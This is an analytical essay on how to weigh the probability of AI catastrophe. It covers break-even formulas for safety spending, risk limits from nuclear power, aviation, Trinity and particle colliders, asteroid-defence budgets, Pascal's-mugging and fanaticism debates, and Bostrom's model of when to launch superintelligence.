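If L counts only the 340 million people in the United States and values each life at $10 million, it comes to $3.4 quadrillion. A $10 billion research budget that removed 1% of the risk would then break even at a probability of about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400. If it removed only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 0.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. At that probability, the budget would have to remove at least 3% of the risk to break even.

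If a ten-year moratorium on advanced AI cost the United States 5% of GDP a year, the total would be about $15.5 trillion. If the moratorium removed half the risk, it would break even at a risk of 0.9%, about 30 times the break-even probability for the research budget. If companies moved their work abroad and the moratorium removed only a tenth of the risk, it would break even at 4.6%. These inputs are illustrative, and they leave out any deaths that AI would have prevented in those years. Still, under these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 0.5% could consistently support the research and oppose the moratorium.

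The formula compares an action with doing nothing, but a different action may be better. Suppose strict testing would cost $100 billion and remove 30% of the risk. The moratorium would cost another $15.4 trillion and remove a further 20% of the risk, so it would be better than testing only if the probability were above 2.3%.

The fraction r may also depend on p. If AI is dangerous because controlling a very capable system is extremely hard, a given research budget will probably remove a smaller share of the risk than if the danger came from carelessness. A higher estimate of the risk therefore strengthens the case for a measure only if it would still work in the circumstances that make the risk high.

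### When Jones's model recommends spending nothing

Jones derives a condition of this kind for the first dollar of safety spending. If people value that dollar more as consumption than as protection, the best budget is zero. He approximates this as

ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years before the danger comes. W is the number of years of income people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk.

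In Jones's baseline case, ξ is 0.5 and T is 10. The rest of a person's life, valued from ten years ahead, is worth about 120 years of consumption, and spending can remove half of a 1% risk, so W is 120 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.6. The product of ξ, T and W is 3, which is above the cut-off of 1, so people should spend. Since W is proportional to the initial risk, the product falls to 1 when the risk is about 0.33%. Without his approximation, the cut-off is a risk of about 0.24%. He gives 0.1% as an example of a risk too small to justify any spending. Above the cut-off, the recommended budget rises steeply.

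The cut-off depends as much on how effective the spending is as on how large the risk is. If spending could remove only a tenth of the danger instead of half, the product would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero even at a risk of 1%.

The mismatch between one year of cost and ten years of spending also affects these results, and correcting it raises the cut-off tenfold, to about 2.4%. The superforecasters' median, about 0.05% per decade, is below both the original and corrected cut-offs. The AI experts' median of 3% by 2100 is about 0.4% per decade, which is between the two. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that even a 1% probability justifies "economically large" action. With his baseline inputs, this holds only before the correction.

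Some safety work could still be worth funding if the risk is below the cut-off, because a small, well-chosen project could achieve more per dollar than Jones's formula assumes.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a maximum probability in advance instead of calculating a break-even point for every decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two such limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. American nuclear regulators also use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for reactor core damage,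 though such an accident would not necessarily kill anyone.

When a risk falls between the two British limits, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They decide what is reasonably practicable by comparing the cost of a measure with how much it would reduce the risk, so even an industry with fixed limits needs something like the break-even calculation for these risks.

### The Trinity test and particle colliders

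These limits were designed for accidents that most people would survive, but physicists have occasionally had to ask what probability of destroying the world would be acceptable.

In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe calculated that this was incredibly unlikely, and Emil Konopinski and others then showed why in more detail. In a 1959 interview, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had approved the first test, Trinity, after learning that the chance of catastrophe was slightly below a figure that later sources give differently. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, while Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire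 with a Nuclear Weapon* give it as three in a million, which is nine times as high.

Neither figure seems to have come from a calculation. Kent found no basis for deriving a probability in Konopinski's analysis, and Bethe wrote that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". Even so, Compton apparently never corrected the interview. Kent infers that Compton did consider a risk of about three in a million borderline acceptable, at least in wartime. With today's population, that risk would mean 24,000 expected deaths.

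Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle collider in New York, might create *strangelets*, hypothetical particles that could convert all the matter around them. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Busza and colleagues, concludes that established physical laws "firmly" exclude such disasters. As a further check, the physicists calculated an upper bound on the risk, using the fact that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic ray strikes. Over ten years of experiments, the bound ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

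Kent objected to an early version in which they said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After his criticism, they withdrew the reassurance and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Even the later bound of 1 in 100,000 allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive. Kent stresses that these are upper bounds, not estimates, so the true risk could be far smaller or zero.

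Another group, Dar and colleagues, put the upper bound at 1 in 50 million, or 120 expected deaths. The break-even formula shows why this was not obviously low enough. Suppose the collider's discoveries were worth $1 billion and each life was worth $10 million. Cancelling the experiments would remove the whole risk, so r is 1, and cancelling would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 1 in 60 million. The upper bound was higher than that, so it could not justify the experiments by itself, and the case for going ahead relied on the theoretical arguments.

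Kent proposed a much stricter limit. He calculated that, to match the standards regulators apply to radiation, the risk of global catastrophe should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even without counting future lives. That is six expected deaths every million years. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate such a low risk, because the argument for it would itself need less than a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of being wrong. He also made the more practical suggestion that people with no stake in an experiment should help agree on a limit well beforehand.

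Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that the Large Hadron Collider in Europe posed no danger, because cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes. They did not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. AI developers cannot make a similar argument, since there is no natural precedent for an AI system more capable than people.

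The table converts these limits to a common unit, the chance that a given person dies in a year. The figures for air passengers are based on ten flights a year, totalling 20 hours in the air. The last column shows how many of the world's 8 billion people would die each year, on average, if everyone faced the same risk. The actual risk of flying comes from Noetel, and the AI rows spread the medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament evenly over the years to 2100.

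| Limit or estimate | Chance of death per person per year | Expected deaths per year if everyone is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear limit, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British nuclear limit, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| American aviation limit | 1 in 50 million | 160 |
| Actual risk of flying | 1 in 3 million | 2,700 |
| Compton's figure (higher version, for one test) | 1 in 330,000 | 24,000 |
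| Kent's limit | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 1 in 2,600 | 3.1 million |

The AI experts' estimate is unacceptable by the British standard. The superforecasters' estimate is in the middle range, where operators must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonable. But the British limits protect individuals from a single plant, and few people live near any one plant. A risk of 1 in a million a year may be negligible to each person, yet if everyone faces it, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. Kent's limit is so much lower than the others because he considers total deaths rather than the danger to one person.

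### Proposed limits for AI

AI developers seldom state a maximum acceptable probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues find that most use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger safety measures. For example, a company might add protections once a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Reaching that threshold shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is, since that also depends on who wants such a weapon and what other obstacles they face.

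Developers also often judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds compared with a baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. Ten releases that each added 0.1 percentage points to the risk would together add about one percentage point, even if each looked acceptable compared with the last.

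*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises companies and governments to agree on limits in discussions with various affected groups, and to include a safety margin for errors in the estimates. For instance, if the estimates could be ten times too low, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require an estimate below 1 in 100,000.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system before they release it. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes Compton's supposed calculation as the model for this proposal. The precedent is awkward because Compton's figure probably never came from a calculation, and well-understood physics settled the question in 1945. Requiring a calculation would still force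 companies to state their assumptions, which outsiders could criticize.

*The Economics of p(doom)* considers the highest probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster growth AI might bring. It notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned estimates of about 10% to 25% but continue to develop AI. Even spread over a century, a 10% risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable.

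The public may tolerate much less risk. In Noetel's survey of 933 Australians, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Someone with 40 years left would lose 0.4 years on average by accepting that risk and gain almost 20, so many of those who refused were presumably thinking of more than their own life expectancy. They may have cared about other people or future generations, or doubted that the benefits would arrive.

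Survey respondents were told exactly how much a delay would increase safety, which nobody knows in practice. They were also asked what risk is acceptable, and people can find a risk unacceptable without wanting to prioritize reducing it over everything else.

### What people spend

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroids because either might kill everyone, and because a country that reduces either danger also protects other countries. The annual probability of an impact that might cause civilization to collapse is about 1 in 700,000. The United States spent about $4 million a year on planetary defence when Posner wrote, less than $2 billion in total from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

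Chevalier guesses that this work has halved the danger. Over ten years, that would lower each American's chance of death by about 1.2 in 100,000 and save 4,000 American lives in expectation. At a cost of $3 billion, each life saved costs about $750,000, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model assigns to a life ten years from now. Her calculation assumes that any asteroid large enough to destroy a city would kill every American if it hit the United States. Excluding those smaller asteroids would raise the cost per life saved to about $1.2 million, still far below the values usually assigned to a life.

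Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the budget is nonetheless small because people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or because they value preventing extinction less than the sum of the lives it would save. Countries can also leave the cost to others. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. This problem could be worse with AI, because a country that restrains its own developers gives others a reason to move faster. In September 2025, Chevalier reported that Congress and the president had kept funding planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

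Figures for AI safety are less reliable. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million but gives no source and does not define what counts. Based on Jones's uncorrected results, it argues that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much, which is more than three orders of magnitude (the "OOMs" of the title).

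The table lists these amounts next to proposed spending. It leaves out nuclear power plant safety because most of that cost is part of building and running the plants.

| Danger | Amount | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, United States | $300 million in 2025 | NASA's planetary defence | Chevalier |
| Asteroids, Europe | $193 million a year | A generous estimate based on one mission | Chevalier |
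| AI, worldwide | Just over $100 million in 2024 | "AI safety", undefined | Impatient_Longtermist |
| AI, United States | Over $310 billion a year | Proposed minimum, 1% of GDP | Gilson |
| AI, United States | Up to $1 billion a year | Proposed research and governance work | Shulman and Thornley |
| Nuclear war, United States | Up to $1 billion a year | Proposed measures | Shulman and Thornley |
| Pandemics, United States | About $30 billion a year | Proposed preparedness programme | Shulman and Thornley |
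| COVID-19, United States | Nearly 4% of a year's GDP | Lost output during the pandemic, not preparedness | Jones |

### What the next dollar achieves

The superforecasters' estimate for AI is about 35 times the annual probability of a civilization-ending asteroid. If society spent the same amount per unit of risk on every danger, matching the American asteroid budget would mean spending about $10 billion a year on AI safety, or about $80 billion using the AI experts' estimate.

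Under Parson's formula for the best budget, E = a × P × L, spending on asteroids and AI should be proportional to the expected loss (P × L) from each only if a, which measures how well spending works, is the same for both. Astronomers know how to find asteroids and have tested a way to deflect one, but nobody has comparable evidence about how well AI safety research works.

A better approach is to compare how many expected lives the next dollar would save if spent on each danger. Suppose another $1 billion would remove 20% of the asteroid risk but only 0.1% of the AI risk, and that either disaster would kill all 8 billion people. On the superforecasters' estimate, the money would save about 2,300 expected lives a year if spent on asteroids and 400 if spent on AI, even though AI is the greater danger. If it would remove 1% of the AI risk instead, it would save 4,000 expected lives a year,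 and AI would be the better choice. A budget is best divided when the next dollar would save the same number of expected lives on either danger.

The same reasoning applies to the low cost per life in Chevalier's asteroid calculation, which is an average for money already spent. To conclude that the budget is too small, she has to assume that further spending would work equally well. If astronomers had already found nearly all the dangerous asteroids, another telescope might achieve very little.

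Comparisons between safety budgets and companies' investment in AI have a similar weakness. If a company doubled its spending on computer chips, the share of its spending that went to safety would fall, but its safety projects would be no less useful. The investment matters to the calculation if it makes catastrophe more likely or changes which safety measures would work.

Money for AI safety could also go to causes outside catastrophe prevention. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $10 billion would save two million people. Spending $10 billion on research that removed 1% of the AI risk would save as many people worldwide only if the probability of catastrophe were at least 2.5%, compared with the 0.03% needed to pass the American cost-benefit test. The charities probably could not spend an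 extra $10 billion at $5,000 per life, so the threshold would be lower than 2.5%. Impatient_Longtermist agreed with the comparison but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the higher value of a statistical life.

Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much each dollar reduces the risk, and observed that many people working on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. Safety research might, for example, help companies build more capable systems sooner. If a programme increased the risk, r would be negative, and no probability of catastrophe would be high enough to justify it.

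## Is the argument a Pascal's mugging?

Critics often call the case for spending on AI risk a *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff compels an expected-value maximizer to act. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they could lose by believing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

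In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal finds a promise of that much money far harder to believe. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸/10¹⁶, or 100 days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

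Pascal loses because his utility has no upper limit. To him, 2,000 happy days are worth exactly twice as much as 1,000, and the value keeps rising in proportion to the number of days. If he gives the promise probability p and values his wallet at c, any payoff above c/p makes the deal attractive, and the mugger can name any payoff he likes. Pascal could avoid this only by lowering p at least as fast as the promises grow, as he did when the mugger was offering money.

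Yudkowsky argued that under a standard way of assigning probabilities, the probability of a threat doesn't shrink as fast as its stakes can grow. In his example, a mugger threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger still. The standard method, Solomonoff induction, is a formal version of Occam's razor that roughly halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Ten more bits make a hypothesis about 1,000 times less likely, but a few bits are enough to add an arrow, which multiplies the number of lives by far more than 1,000.

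Some readers replied that paying might be just as likely to kill those people as refusing, so the two possibilities cancel out. But the mugger's threat is at least slight evidence that paying is safer, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. He had no solution, and worried about an AI that would follow the calculation.

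### Three probabilities

People who work on AI safety often answer the charge by pointing out that p(doom) is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a story to show why this isn't enough. Everyone in the story knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send all of humanity to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth, but the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%. You would still keep your wallet, since giving it up would almost certainly change nothing.

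Here too, the relevant quantity is the risk reduction, d, not the overall risk, p. But d is much larger for a whole field than for one contributor, so we need to distinguish three probabilities: the overall risk, the field's reduction of it, and one contributor's share of that reduction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the whole field of AI safety removes a tenth of that risk, and 10,000 people contribute equally.

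| Event | Probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 10% | 800 million lost |
| The field prevents this | 1% | 80 million saved |
| An average contributor's share | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 saved |

One in a million is a small probability, but 8,000 lives in expectation is a lot for one career. The next person to join may achieve less than the average, because earlier recruits have taken the most promising work. If she achieves 1% of the average, she saves 80 lives in expectation, as many as someone who gives $10,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for $5,000. She might reasonably choose the charity on cost-effectiveness, without any special rule against small probabilities.

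Thornley thinks that one person's chance of averting catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough", because almost anyone is within about four personal connections of presidents and the heads of AI companies. These connections are weak evidence, because people campaigning on any other issue have them too, and they don't show whether a president would listen or whether listening would help.

A commenter on the post objected that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and assume that governments can greatly lower the risk. The exchange ended in some agreement. It seems safe enough to leave that assumption unstated when discussing governments, but not the assumption that an individual can greatly lower the risk.

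Another commenter argued that small contributions are not a Pascal's mugging if they add up to a large one. If all 10,000 contributors did nothing because one in a million seemed negligible, they would together give up 80 million expected lives. This argument works only when the contributions do add up. If a million people each gave the mugger a wallet, the chance that he had magical powers would be no greater, because he is lying to all of them or to none. Likewise, if no available method could make a very capable system safe, 10,000 researchers would achieve no more than one. The answer for the individual therefore depends on the 1% figure for the whole field, which is an assumption.

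### Elections and seat belts

In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Robert Wiblin compares reducing existential risk with political campaigning. He puts the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He has never heard anyone dismiss volunteering merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though some people think the candidates are too alike for it to be worthwhile. He guesses that a talented person who devoted a lifetime to preventing a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only one or two orders of magnitude lower than the volunteer's.

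That puts the chance between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. In expectation, a career would then save between 8,000 and eight of the people now alive, and a $40,000 donation to the charity above would also save eight. So the comparison with elections may show that AI safety work isn't a Pascal's mugging without showing that it is a good use of a career. The election odds also have some basis in past results and polls, whereas Wiblin admits that his figure for catastrophes is a guess.

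People also take precautions against very unlikely accidents. Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face, and regulators ask for failure probabilities far below one in a million. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point to motorcycle helmets and seat belts, which people use although any one trip is very unlikely to end in a fatal crash. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that seat belts are sensible but disputes that they show people would, or should, make large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance. Wearing a belt takes almost no effort, and a driver may do it on every trip as a general policy against the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which is about 1 in 100.

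The idea of a general policy also helps the case for AI safety, since one contributor is a small part of the field, roughly as one trip is a small part of a lifetime of driving. But a contributor, unlike a driver, needs thousands of other people to carry out the policy.

### Counting future generations

The charge is much harder to answer when the stakes include everyone who might ever live. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour builds a mugging from the longtermists' own figures. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery also makes the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a credence (a degree of belief) of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real. His credence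 in the whole story is therefore one in a quadrillion. Bostrom's 2013 calculation put the number of possible future lives at 10 quadrillion, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

The stranger here can use facts about how long the Earth will stay habitable instead of claiming magical powers, as long as the listener won't rule out an unlikely story. Bostrom's example was a reduction in risk of one in 100 million, which is far larger than one in a quadrillion, but someone could put the smaller number into the same arithmetic.

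Pascal objects that humanity may die out later anyway. He puts the chance at 99%, and the mugger cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. This cut is too large if the danger is spread evenly over the billion years, because humanity would probably last a long time before it died out. About a fifth of the expected lives would remain, so the pint would still save two lives in expectation.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that later risks can shrink the stakes far more than this, and that calculations of astronomical value overstate them by leaving those risks out. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has a chance r of dying out in every century. If it survives the present century, it can expect to last

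1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

centuries, counting this one. Lowering the present century's risk by d is then worth d × v/r. If r is 10%, humanity can expect ten centuries, which at Bostrom's one billion people at a time means 10 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. That is close to the number of people alive now. Even removing the whole of this century's risk, so that d equals r, would be worth only v, a single century, however high r is. Someone who thinks every century will be very dangerous therefore has less reason than she might expect to care about surviving this one for the sake of later generations.

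Longtermists can reply that the danger is unusually high now and will fall once humanity has learned to manage its most powerful technologies, a view known as the *time of perils* hypothesis. A billion years is ten million centuries, so for 10¹⁶ lives to be about right, the risk in each later century would have to be well below one in ten million. But giving this even a 1% chance puts an expected 10¹⁴ lives at stake, 10,000 times as many as without the hypothesis, so a small probability of a vast future again dominates the calculation, this time within the estimate of L.

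The mugging can still work when only present people count. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 8 billion lives is worth 0.000008 lives in expectation, so paying £2 for the pint works out at £250,000 per life, far less than governments pay. The fault must then lie in Pascal's credence. He has no evidence for one in a quadrillion, and names it only because he thinks the story isn't impossible. If he lowered it a hundredfold, the pint would no longer be worth buying to protect the 8 billion, and the mugger could not raise the stakes, because there is nobody else to threaten. If 10¹⁶ people were at stake, Pascal's credence would have to be about a million times lower still for him to refuse.

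Balfour's mugger finally makes a worse threat, that the future itself will mug Pascal for the rest of his life. If Pascal drives to one grocery shop, he is very slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is on the way to sign a peace treaty. If he drives to the other, its bright orange packaging may put some future leader in an aggressive mood. Pascal suggests treating such possibilities as equal, since nobody can work them out. The mugger replies that they are almost certainly not exactly equal, and that with so many lives at stake, the difference decides where an expected-value maximizer should shop. Most people would see this as a reason to distrust expected-value maximization.

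Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, reaches a different result by treating extinction as an infinite loss. Any plausible chance that AI destroys humanity would then outweigh AI's finite benefits. But humanity might also face a threat that only a superintelligent AI could stop, so a world without AI carries a plausible chance of infinite loss too. Leben cancels the two infinities and concludes that AI's ordinary benefits decide the matter in its favour. This cancellation works only if the loss is infinite. If the loss were finite, however large, a 10% chance of extinction from AI would outweigh a 0.1% chance of extinction without it.

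### What it costs to refuse the mugger

Philosophers have looked for a principle that rejects the mugger's offer without ruling out sensible long shots. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any such principle has consequences that are hard to accept. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering new swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

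Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles falls into one of three groups. On a *timid* theory, there is at least one trade of this kind in which no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for the slight fall in its probability. On a *reckless* theory, a large enough payoff at any probability, however tiny, is better than any sure thing. (Other philosophers call this *fanaticism*.) On the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C, so every trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first. Most of the debate has been about whether to accept timidity or recklessness.

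One timid policy is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a version called Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. In its simple form, which outcomes it ignores depends on how finely someone describes them. Ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, and a person who listed them separately would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this with a version they call tail discounting, which instead ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties.

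Even then, results near the threshold are strange. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. The policy also accepts some very long shots, since a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff beats any certain payoff. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise way of applying the idea leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences.

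Wiblin objects that a threshold treats individuals and groups differently. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a person with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe should do something else, but 100 such people considering the project together would have a 1 in 10,000 chance and should go ahead. The forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes work by Petra Kosonen, who argues that longtermism survives the discounting of small probabilities. One of her answers applies the threshold to what people achieve together. On an estimate she uses, spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which is small but far above the odds that a mugger offers.

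Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates small objective chances from small credences that reflect ignorance about how the world works. A ticket in a fair lottery has a known chance of winning, while Pascal's one in a quadrillion only measures how unsure he is. Someone who rounded down only such credences could ignore the mugger and still buy lottery tickets and watch for asteroids. Estimates of AI risk are also credences, but the rule would apply only to tiny ones, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is too large to count.

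A *bounded utility function* puts a ceiling on the value of outcomes. If nothing could be worth more than a trillion lives, Balfour's pint would be worth at most a thousandth of a life, while a programme to protect the 8 billion people now alive could keep nearly all of its value. But the value of further benefits would then depend on how much good there already is. Beckstead and Thomas object that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be almost worthless if enough good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. They also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is near its ceiling and further benefits add very little value. The utopia's citizens might therefore do better to help a few people in the unlikely event that the conspiracy is real than to help everybody in the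 likely event that it isn't. So a bounded utility function, which was supposed to stop people from betting on remote possibilities, can lead them to do so.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks such consequences are worse than accepting the long shots. In his test case, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence in the distant future. He admits that his intuition favours the bed nets, but he doubts that anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. This doubt weakens the case against fanaticism more than it supports fanaticism,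 because Wilkinson's positive arguments also rest on intuitions. One of these is that what happened in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect how we rank our choices today.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) agrees that the intuitions against fanaticism can't all be satisfied. The debate matters to longtermists. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest against their view, and cite Wilkinson in reply.

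Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every payoff is finite. Someone who maximizes expected utility would therefore trade the result of one such gamble, whatever it was, for a second gamble of the same kind, even though the two were equally good beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected utility.

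They also show that, on very weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. She would choose the positronium research over saving 8 billion lives for certain. She might still work on AI safety, but only if she thought it gave her a better chance of an infinite future.

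## What would be lost by slowing AI down?

If advanced AI could cure diseases or make people much richer, slowing it down would delay those benefits, and most of the calculations so far leave that out. Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for speed, though longtermists often cite his estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives in favour of caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today and asks when they should want someone to launch a *superintelligence*, roughly an AI far more capable than people.

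### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease soon will. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because forgoing superintelligence would not make anyone safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could develop treatments that reverse ageing.

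He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone's chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, x would have to be below 33%. If life also became twice as good, those 60 years would count as 120, and the limit would be 67%.

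The 97% limit is based only on average life expectancy. At a risk of 96%, the average would rise from 40 years to 56, but everyone would probably die at once. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

### How long to wait

Safety research may lower the risk, but people die while they wait for it. In Bostrom's timing model, a launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and this probability falls at a rate r, so that it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. Each person's annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Her expected years of life are

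E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. E is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

or at once if the risk is already lower. Another year of waiting gives her about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. What she gains is a cut in the remaining risk, and as that risk shrinks, so does the gain.

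The table applies this formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

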